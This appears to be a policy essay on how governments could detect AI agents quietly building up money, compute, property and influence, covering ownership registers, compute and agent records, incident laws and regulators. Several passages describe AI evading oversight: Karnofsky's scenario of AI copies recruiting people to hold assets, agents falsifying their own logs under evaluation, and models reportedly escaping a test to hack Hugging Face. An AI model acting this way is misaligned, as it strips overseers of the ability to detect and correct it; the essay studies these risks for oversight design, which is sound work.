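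The longer a hidden business runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. If the chance of exposure were 20 per cent each year, only about 5 per cent of such businesses would stay hidden for the 13 years in Xu and Shulman's example. At 5 per cent a year, about half would. The real chance is unknown, and it probably rises as the business grows. That makes slow growth safer in any single year but leaves more years in which the business could be exposed.

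For criminals, the evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. Smith's play counts raised suspicion early, but he kept collecting royalties for years, and North Korea's workers drew wages from hundreds of companies. Large schemes usually seem to produce warnings, but the authorities act on them much less reliably.

A customer's size can also be hard to see when its business is spread across several firms, as Archegos's banks discovered. A customer who rents compute from five cloud providers may likewise look medium-sized to each of them, and none has a general duty to add up the total.

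Lawful businesses are the hardest case for the argument. Suppose a company with three employees uses AI agents to make $50 million a year from mobile games. It pays its taxes and names its real owner. If its bank asks where the money comes from, "app stores" is a true and sufficient answer. The company's size has revealed its income to the bank, the app stores and the tax office, but none of them has any reason to find out what its AI agents do or what the owner plans to buy next.

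Growing large therefore often exposes unexplained money but rarely exposes the use of AI. An unauthorised agent would be caught more often than a company because it can't truthfully explain its money without revealing itself. It would be much harder to catch if a willing person registered the business and answered the bank's questions.

### From money to compute, property and influence

Money is useful only if its owner can spend it well, and AI agents still spend badly. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models money to buy data and services for a client. They estimated that the best model wasted $21 of every $100 and the worst about $71. Nine of the 12 fell for a dishonest seller at least once, usually by paying twice or paying above the listed price. If an agent could otherwise double its money each year, wasting 21 per cent of what it reinvested would cut its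 annual growth from 100 per cent to 58 per cent. The tests covered purchases of information, so an agent might do better or worse with other goods.

People can avoid most of this waste by making the purchases themselves. Compute is the easiest resource to buy, but the quantities that matter most are expensive. Suppose an advanced chip costs $3 an hour to rent. Smith's $8 million would rent about 300 chips for a year, and the nearly $800 million that the US Treasury attributes to North Korea's workers in 2024 would rent about 30,000. A few hundred chips can run many copies of an existing model, but the largest developers train new models on hundreds of thousands of chips. A successful criminal could therefore become a heavy user of AI without coming close to building a rival to the leading models.

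*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, explains why running many copies of an AI system might be enough to build up resources unnoticed. It estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI system could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. They could also recruit people to rent servers and buy buildings for them. Because the property would officially belong to those people, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

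Karnofsky's scenario assumes AI systems that work together against humans and match human workers at nearly everything done on a computer. The 2026 tests do not support this. His point about ownership applies much sooner, because a criminal or a company can also buy through someone else. A deed or lease lists a person or a company but does not have to include where the money came from.

Large computing sites are harder to disguise than office buildings or flats because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. In Memphis, for example, xAI's neighbours noticed its gas turbines. A state has more freedom to build on its own territory, although export controls can restrict its supply of advanced chips. Others can leave fewer physical signs by renting capacity in existing data centres, but the cloud provider then holds most of the information about what they are doing.

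Buying influence costs much less than building a data centre. In the United States, political campaigns must name their larger donors and professional lobbyists must register, but some nonprofits can spend money on politics without publicly naming their funders. A person can also gain influence by buying a newspaper, funding research or employing many people in one town. Campaign records would list someone who had made $100 million with AI agents as a software entrepreneur, if they listed them at all.

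## What would monitoring across all sectors have to record?

Sector-neutral monitoring applies to a firm because of its size, owners, compute or use of AI agents, whatever its industry. It would give an authority a reason to ask about the AI agents at a three-employee games company that makes $50 million a year with them. People outside the company otherwise have little reason to ask. An authority could record six things about any business: who owns it, what money it receives, how much compute it uses, which developer supplies its AI, which AI agents act for it, and what goes wrong. Governments already collect some of this information, mostly for other purposes, though the United States has recently stopped collecting part of it.

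### Who owns the firm

An investigator who has a company's name can use a register of beneficial owners to find the person who owns or controls it, then search for that person's other companies. The second search matters more for monitoring AI, because one owner could use the same agents to run a games studio, a record label and a translation agency. Without a register, these could look like three unrelated small businesses.

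The United States built such a register and then gave up most of it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021, and FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024. About 32 million companies had to file, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). Courts blocked the rule for a time, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every domestic company, leaving about 20,000 foreign ones. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. The foreign companies don't have to name any American owners.

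The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners and announces that FinCEN will delete what Americans have already reported. The exemption rests legally in part on a finding that these reports would not be highly useful to investigators. That finding is hard to test because the reporting requirement lasted only about 15 months and courts suspended it for part of that time.

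US banks still have to identify a company's owners when it opens an account. FinCEN calls this an important control, although Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN must now revise the requirement too. The information is therefore scattered across the banks. FinCEN can ask them to search for a named suspect in a money laundering or terrorism case, but it can't use their files to notice that one person's companies have together become very large.

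The EU is making its beneficial ownership registers easier to search. A 2015 directive required member states to set them up (Transparency International EU, *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026). The EU's highest court ended general public access in 2022 on privacy grounds. A newer directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, which it presumes for journalists, academics and civil society groups whose work concerns money laundering (Transparency International, *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, 2025). The deadline for most of the directive's remaining provisions is July 2027 (eucrim, *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*). An accompanying regulation will apply one definition of ownership across the EU, starting at a stake of 25 per cent, and a European platform will connect the national registers (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

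Registers depend on what companies declare, so a person who lends their name to the real owner can be listed as the owner. Registers also generally leave out freelancers who work without a company. Even an accurate entry contains nothing about AI, and it would help monitoring across all sectors mainly by connecting the other records.

### What money it receives

A tax return shows a company's income once a year, often many months after the company earned it. Online platforms send tax offices some information about their sellers, but invoice reporting can give much more detail. Since 2019, Italian businesses have sent most domestic invoices through a government system, which forwards each one to the customer and gives the tax authority a copy. Within days, the authority can see who the seller and buyer are, the amount, and a description of the goods or services. It could see that a company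 had doubled its sales since the spring without waiting for the annual return.

The EU adopted a law in March 2025 that will introduce similar reporting for trade between its member states. From July 2030, a business that sells to a business in another EU country will have to issue an electronic invoice and report its contents promptly. The United States has no comparable system, because governments collect invoices mainly to enforce value added tax, which the US doesn't have. The IRS relies instead on annual returns and on forms that leave out many smaller payments.

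A tax authority could learn more by comparing income with wages. The games company brings in about $16.7 million for each of its three employees. Few large companies bring in more than a few million dollars per employee, so the figure would stand out even if every tax return were correct. An investment company or the owner of a valuable patent could have an equally high figure without using any AI, so the comparison would justify questioning the company but would not show whether it used AI.

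A record limited to sales and profits would also miss some of a firm's resources. A firm can use loans and derivative contracts to control far more money than it receives, and gains on its investments may not count as income until it sells them.

### How much compute it uses

Cloud providers already measure what each customer uses because they have to send a bill. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report the totals twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls. The provider would calculate each customer's total as:

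compute = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Take a customer with 300 chips, about as many as Michael Smith's forfeited royalties would rent for a year. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, the total for a year is:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 × 300 = about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on advanced models starts at 10²⁶. This customer would need more than two and a half years to reach the EU's threshold and about 26 years to reach California's. Both thresholds suit the training of new models, so an authority that used them to monitor customers would overlook someone running many copies of an existing model.

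Monitoring would also have to record which customer each usage total belongs to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes identity checks modelled on those in banking, in which a cloud provider would establish a large customer's beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the provider count the hours a customer's chips run and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

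In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers only. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to BIS. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The government has since taken a different approach to customers linked to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely in a third country (BIS, 2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts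 the threshold for significant compute at 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold applies to the combined total for data centres that work as one system.

The rule does not mention the customer's industry. It also classifies customers by their ultimate parent company, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. Both features are useful for sector-neutral monitoring, but the rule applies to a small group of countries. An American or French company could rent ten times as many chips without triggering it.

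Cloud records leave out companies that own their chips. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, which is why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a platform where providers share information. Sharing it would make the privacy problem worse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy law. It also raises doubts about whether monitoring the content of customers' work would be legally or commercially workable on the necessary scale, and leaves open whether heavy use would look unusual enough for a provider to notice misuse.

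### Which developer supplies its AI

Most firms that use AI pay a developer or a cloud company for access to a model instead of renting chips, so the supplier has the best record of how much AI they use. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four such suppliers and found that all of them identify the account behind a request and can keep logs linked to it, though their checks on customers are less strict than those a bank must make. The logs also vary in what they record. Google's cloud service always records administrative changes, but recording who accessed data is a separate setting.

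No major law requires these suppliers to tell an authority who their largest customers are. The laws on advanced AI regulate developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers.

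The Act puts fewer duties on the firms that use the models as agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of its requirements for systems apply only to high-risk ones. The Act also divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the business that uses the product. Reed and colleagues explain that none of them has full information, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know those weaknesses.

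California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It places the most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on safety plans and incident reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

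Outsiders can use what a developer publishes to check whether it keeps its promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, did this in September. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. It could notice that documents were missing, but it had no way to inspect systems that OpenAI used only internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US regulators station inspectors at plants and give them live access to monitoring data.

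Anyone can download some capable models and run them without an account. A supplier's customer records would not include these users, although a cloud provider might have a record of any chips they rented.

### Which AI agents act for it

AI agents increasingly make decisions for their users, such as what to buy or what to post on social media, according to CyberScoop. When an agent places an order through its user's account, the shop may see only the user's name, address and card details. The shop's records would then show that the user made the purchase, even if the user learned of it afterwards.

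An identifier for each agent would add the missing information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this idea as "traceable identity". Each agent would carry a credential that establishes whom it acts for and what that person has authorised. The credential would expire after a set time, and the agent could not pass it to another agent. A shop could check it before accepting an order, and an investigator could use it later to attribute a purchase. If the developer materially changed the underlying model, someone would have to confirm the credential again.

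*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares identifiers for AI agents to business registration and would tie each agent to a legal person responsible for it. It notes that the EU's database of high-risk systems does not cover agents outside the AI Act's high-risk list, which are probably the majority.

An agent's identifier has to distinguish it from other copies of the same agent, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Suppose a company runs 500 identical agents and one of them pays a supplier that does not exist. If the record named only the model, investigators could not tell from it which agent had made the payment.

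Investigators also need a log of what each agent did. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the system watching the agent should write this log, because agents under evaluation in July falsified their own logs. It also proposes that every organisation keep a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because an agent can otherwise keep working after the employee who set it up has left.

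Congress has two proposals on agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for listing agents, verifying who built and operates them, and withdrawing their access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents,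 while other businesses would receive guidance. The bill is about security inside each organisation's network, so a company could keep an excellent list of its agents without sending it to any authority.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act covers agents that consumers use on platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers. According to CyberScoop, people could choose an agent from a provider that meets federal security and identity standards. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes a federal registry of trusted agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. Such a registry would mainly help people find agents they can trust, and an owner who wanted to keep an agent private would have little reason to apply.

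Congress had passed neither proposal by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Compulsory registration would also be hard to enforce, because an agent working through a person's own account can look exactly like that person. A register of every agent would include millions of shopping assistants, so an authority would learn more from registering only agents that can spend large sums, sign contracts or start many copies of themselves.

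### What goes wrong

A common incident record would collect reports of AI failures and misuse from every industry in one format. New York's law comes fairly close for the largest developers. Its incident form will include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI. New York's office may accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead of its own, according to Davis Polk. In February 2025, the OECD published a voluntary common format for governments.

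The definition of an incident matters more than the form. Under California's SB 53, an incident generally qualifies only if someone dies or is physically injured, a catastrophic risk comes about, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls the omission a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

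The break-in also led to a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading developers to report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to restrict or shut down a dangerous model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

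None of these laws and bills would require a music distributor to report automated plays, or an employer to report a programmer whose identity turned out to be invented. To cover such cases, the definition would have to include suspected large-scale deception using AI, as well as AI agents that act beyond their owner's authorisation. A wider definition would produce many more reports, and banks' experience with suspicious activity reports suggests that officials would not follow up most of them. Even the widest definition would not cover a lawful AI business in which nothing has gone wrong.

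### Joining the records together

An official who held all six records without linking them would learn little more than banks, platforms and tax offices already know. The design has to link each owner's records and include a way to choose which owners are worth examining.

The trigger for monitoring can't depend on the sector, because a list of industries would recreate the gaps that monitoring is meant to close. The chip rule and the AI Kill Switch Act already use amounts of compute and money instead. But the chip rule's thresholds are meant for chip customers in a few countries, and the Act's are meant for the largest developers, so the three-employee games company would fall outside both. It trains no model, and as an American company it doesn't have to report its owners to FinCEN.

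A threshold for businesses that use AI would have to be much lower. Suppose a firm had to register if it received more than $10 million a year and let AI agents spend money or sign contracts without approval. That rule would include the games company but miss Michael Smith, who reported about $110,000 a month in 2019, or $1.3 million a year. A $1 million limit would include an operation of his size, but also many shops, builders and dental practices. The condition about agents would exclude most of them for now, but fewer each year as agents become ordinary business software.

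The threshold should apply to everything one person or group controls. Otherwise an owner could receive $10.8 million through twelve companies, at $900,000 each, and stay below even the lower limit. BIS handles this by looking at a customer's ultimate parent. To do the same for American companies, an authority would need to know who owns them, so the exemption from ownership reporting weakens the other five records as well.

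The records also need a common identifier. For companies, a good candidate is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and that each company keeps for life. The EU requires it in reports of share trades, and the public database of these codes lists the parents of many companies. If cloud contracts, agent credentials, tax returns and incident reports all carried the code, an official could find a company's records with one search. But only a few million companies worldwide have one, and it doesn't identify the people who own them, so an ownership register would have to link each company to its owners.

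To act on the records, the authority that receives them also needs the power to demand documents, question the owner and, in serious cases, suspend an agent's access to accounts or compute. It would need some of the records quickly. A yearly ownership report may be frequent enough, because owners seldom change, but an agent can make thousands of purchases between two quarterly reports. Gardhouse and colleagues find that existing institutions check on AI systems only intermittently, which suits products that stay the same between checks. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at controlling the risks of autonomous systems.

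The records would be spread over several agencies and countries, and the law often deliberately keeps them apart. US tax officials generally can't pass a company's return to another agency without specific legal authority, and suspicious activity reports are confidential. These limits protect people from officials who might search their finances for political or personal reasons. Combining the records would make this abuse easier, and a single database of owners, income and AI use would be valuable to hackers. A safer design would leave the records where they are and let officials combine them only for owners above the threshold, with a log of every search.

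The EU has connected its members' national ownership registers, and authorities will be able to search them across borders. There is no equivalent system for compute and incident reports. A company could own its chips in one country, run its agents from another and earn its money in a third, and each government would have only the information that its own law required someone to report.

### Four cases

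Smith's music fraud, North Korea's remote workers, Archegos and a developer's use of its own unreleased model provide a rough test of the design. The table assumes that all six records existed, that the people involved filed them as honestly as they filed their real paperwork, and that an authority could search them together.

| Record | Music fraud | Remote workers | Archegos | Internal deployment |
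|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Little, because the distributors knew Smith | The helpers behind the front companies, but not the workers abroad | Nothing, because the banks knew Hwang | Nothing new |
| Money | Smith's total royalties from every source | Wages for many people going to companies with no real business | The size of the whole portfolio, but only if the record included swaps | The income, but not which model earned it |
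| Compute | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | How much the developer kept for its own use, if it had to report its own chips |
| AI supplier | An unknown musician acquiring thousands of songs a month | Possibly one customer applying for jobs under many names | Nothing | Summaries of catastrophic risks |
| AI agents | Probably nothing, because simple software played the songs | Probably nothing, because the workers were hiding | Nothing | Which agents traded or sold products, and through which accounts |
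| Incidents | A distributor's suspicions in 2018 | Shared addresses and accounts among false employees at different companies | A client repeatedly exceeding one bank's limits | Failures, but not successful trading |

Incident reports would probably have helped most against Smith. One distributor suspected him in 2018, and a report from it would have given an authority his name. The authority could then have used the money record to find his other distributors. The same two records might have exposed the Wangs sooner, because companies that had each discovered one false employee could have learned that their laptops went to the same addresses. The ownership record would have added the names of the people behind the front companies. Under the current US exemption, though, it would contain nothing about those companies.

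Archegos did not depend on AI, so it tests only whether the records could reveal the total size of one client's positions. An income record would have missed most of Hwang's wealth, which consisted of unrealized gains on swaps. The money record would have had to include debts and derivatives, added up across every bank. European dealers were already reporting such swaps, but regulators traced the build-up only after the collapse. The case is therefore at least as strong an argument for making a recipient responsible for checking the totals as it is for collecting more data.

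When a developer uses its best model for its own business, the compute and agent records would be the most informative but also the hardest to check, because the developer owns many of its chips, writes its own agent logs and employs most of the people who understand either. An outside auditor with access to the company's systems could compare the logs with electricity use and bank accounts, but the state laws require only summaries.

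The test starts from people investigators have already identified, which favours the design. An official searching the same records in 2018 would have found Smith among many musicians whom a distributor suspected of buying plays, some of them innocent. The table can't show how many of them the official would have had to investigate before reaching Smith.

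## Who would run it, and what would it cost?

An official looking for people like Michael Smith would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong, because offenders on his scale are rare. Investigating these people takes time and can harm them. The number of false alarms therefore affects both how much monitoring costs and who should do it.

### Most alerts would be false

Take a million business accounts, of which 100 belong to hidden offenders. A test catches 99 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

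offenders flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent accounts flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The test flags about 10,100 accounts, and fewer than one in a hundred of them belongs to an offender. If an investigator spends five hours on each alert and works 1,600 hours a year, checking them all takes about 32 people, which a government could afford. Testing the 32 million or so companies that once had to report their owners to FinCEN would be harder, since the same error rate would produce about 320,000 false alarms and require 1,000 investigators.

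Innocent owners also pay, for example when a bank closes the account of a customer it has doubts about.

Real tests can do much worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A test for hidden offenders that missed the same share would catch about 33 of the 100 and could still raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. Unlike infections, offenders also change their behaviour to avoid a test.

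Testing fewer accounts makes the alerts much more reliable. Suppose a size threshold leaves 20,000 accounts, including 80 of the offenders. The original test then flags 79 offenders and 199 innocent owners, so more than a quarter of the alerts are right. However, the authority never tests the 20 offenders below the threshold. A second, equally accurate test of the 10,098 accounts flagged in the first example would leave 98 offenders and 100 innocent owners, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Both might flag the innocent owner of a valuable patent, who has a large income and no staff.

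This calculation doesn't apply to a lawful company that earns $50 million with AI agents, because an investigator has no offence to confirm or rule out. If the aim is to know that such companies exist, requiring them to register is more useful than testing for suspicious behaviour.

### Four arrangements

Governments could organise the monitoring in four main ways, each of which would give them different parts of the six records.

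| Arrangement | Information it would hold | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators, with a body that covers the gaps | Detailed records on licensed industries; for other firms, whatever the new body can demand | Regulators may use different definitions and keep records to themselves; the new body may have no powers of its own |
| A single AI agency | Registrations, audits and incident reports from large AI users in every industry | It would start with little knowledge of each industry, and companies could concentrate their lobbying on it |
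| A regulator of AI developers only | Model tests, internal deployment, safety incidents and perhaps totals for customers | It would know little about what customers do with a model, especially one they have downloaded |
| Duties on intermediaries | Payments, cloud use, sales and the identity of customers | Each firm would know only its own part, and someone would still have to combine the reports |

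Britain is closest to the first arrangement, but it has no body that covers the gaps. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister says that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Three of them told MPs and peers in February that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single AI regulator, because sector regulators know their own fields. None of the three can stop a company from releasing an AI product.

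The government's 2021 strategy listed contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities among the drawbacks of relying on sector regulators, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The peer Chris Holmes argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that several regulators without AI expertise amount to no competent regulator. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central body, created by statute, to bring the sector regulators together. Some firms, such as game studios, have no sector regulator, so the new body would need its own power to demand their records. It would also need legal authority to share information with other regulators. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, argued that such sharing and compulsory audits would stop technology companies from "forum shopping".

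Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the second arrangement. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that some people harmed by AI get no redress because there is no coordinating body. It called for a single regulator that could set codes of practice, require transparency and punish companies.

On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) proposed a new expert agency for the United States in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. It would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. By "regulatory debt" they mean the problems that build up when a government applies laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. They think rules that cover only a few leading AI developers would be incomplete, because AI also depends on data brokers, cloud providers, search engines and app stores.

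An agency with that remit could collect several of the six records from the companies that hold them. But it would still be an agency for the technology industry, and a hotel chain run by AI agents is only a customer of that industry. Congress would have to write the use of AI agents into the law to give the agency authority over the hotel chain.

The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026) lists more than 20 works that propose or analyse an agency of this kind. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* objects that a new agency needs expertise that existing agencies lack, and that industry may capture it. The first objection is fair for an agency that would judge medical AI, because the FDA already has the experts. It is weaker for one that would link ownership, income and compute across industries, since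 no US agency has that job.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the third arrangement to the US Senate in 2023 when he suggested an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain. Such a regulator would add legal powers that officials now lack, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models only with developers' consent, and no law lets officials insist on access, require incident reports or stop a release.

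A regulator of developers would probably learn more about internal deployment than the other three arrangements would. A British one would be limited because, as the committee notes, most developers of advanced models are based in the United States and China.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a lighter version, in which an industry body modelled on FINRA would oversee developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because the SEC supervises it and Congress has passed securities laws for it to enforce. An AI version would have neither unless Congress acted first.

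Duties on intermediaries can reach every industry because banks and cloud providers have customers in all of them. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a step in this direction. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it extends security rules to data centres and managed IT providers and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports would not cover what customers do with AI.

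The cases of Smith and Archegos show how this arrangement fails when used alone, because no single intermediary could total the whole business. For unwatched sectors, the most promising choice is probably to have intermediaries report totals above a threshold to a body that can question firms in any industry. A specialist regulator would still need to oversee developers' private use of their own models, because a developer that owns its chips can avoid many intermediaries.

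### Objections and replies

The privacy objection is partly constitutional. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The Court allows looser inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but had then recognised only four: alcohol, guns, mining and car scrapyards. The businesses that governments know least about may therefore have the strongest legal protection against inspection.

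Information held by an intermediary has less protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records, though in 2018 it required the government to get a warrant for a phone's location history. An AI agent's log could reveal as much about the agent's owner, so courts might require a warrant for it too.

Monitoring could stay within these limits by starting with statistics. Cloud providers could report how much compute each industry uses without naming customers. An official would see a name only after a specific trigger, such as a business passing the threshold or a credible incident report. An independent reviewer would have to approve any search of the detailed records. Statistics don't always protect anonymity, because most of the total for one town's hotels could come from a single heavy user.

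Small firms would object to the paperwork. If 32 million companies each spent an hour on a new form, the total would be 20,000 working years. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) accepts that low-risk systems should face fewer requirements. A $10 million threshold would exempt nearly every small business, and intermediaries could supply figures they already collect for billing. Incident reports would have to catch smaller frauds, such as Smith's.

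Abuse by governments is a more serious worry, because officials could use a file on every large AI business to punish critics or reward friends. Silkie Carlo of the privacy group Big Brother Watch warned MPs and peers in November 2025 that a surveillance system built for one purpose could easily serve another, as Computer Weekly reported.

This danger would remain if AI were left unregulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this kind of control less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A statute could limit what officials may search for, require a log of every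 search and let a court review it.

Those safeguards depend on a reviewer whom the government can't replace at will. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, leave open whether a commission or a single director would better withstand changes of administration, given the challenges to *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that let Congress protect some agency heads from dismissal. If detailed records stayed with the intermediaries, a hostile government would at least have no single database to take over.

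Developers also worry about trade secrets. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, note that developers often treat training data and design features as proprietary and may refuse to share them. When METR assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the MP Liam Byrne (2026) recounts raising the redactions with Burnham, the prime minister.

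The episode partly answers the objection, because METR's staff saw the evidence. Inspectors can read sensitive material on a company's premises without copying or publishing it, and Burnham raised the possibility of placing independent experts inside the laboratories. Most monitoring of AI users would need less sensitive facts, such as a customer's total compute, which reveals little about how a model works.

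Companies might also move abroad. Microsoft and Meta told the human rights inquiry that they would welcome more consistent global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. That is weak evidence that they would accept national rules in the meantime. A government can reduce the incentive to leave by applying duties wherever a firm has customers or bank accounts. A games company that moves to Singapore still needs an app store to reach American players, so the store could report the company's sales. The American authorities might need Singapore's help to learn about the company's compute.

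Regulators may lack the staff to use what they collect. The budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair calls equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that many AI experts work for the companies that an authority would oversee. It reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined.

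A body that covered the gaps need not be large. At an assumed £100,000 per person, 200 staff would cost £20 million a year, and a levy on the biggest AI suppliers could pay for them, as fees from financial firms pay for the FCA. Much of the total cost would fall on the intermediaries that had to collect and check the records. The example of the AI Security Institute suggests that a public body can attract specialists, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the UK must keep renewing its expertise. Drawing on finance and medicines, Smakman and Davies warn that giving a regulator a second duty to promote growth can weaken its work on safety without much benefit to the public.

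### Limiting the damage instead

Even a well-staffed authority would miss some offenders, so governments also have to limit the harm those offenders can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making models well behaved and restricting access to them will not be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses resilience to mean society's ability to keep adapting as AI changes, which includes preventing harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

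After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account, as Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The extra account helps whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or an AI agent, so nobody has to identify the attacker first.

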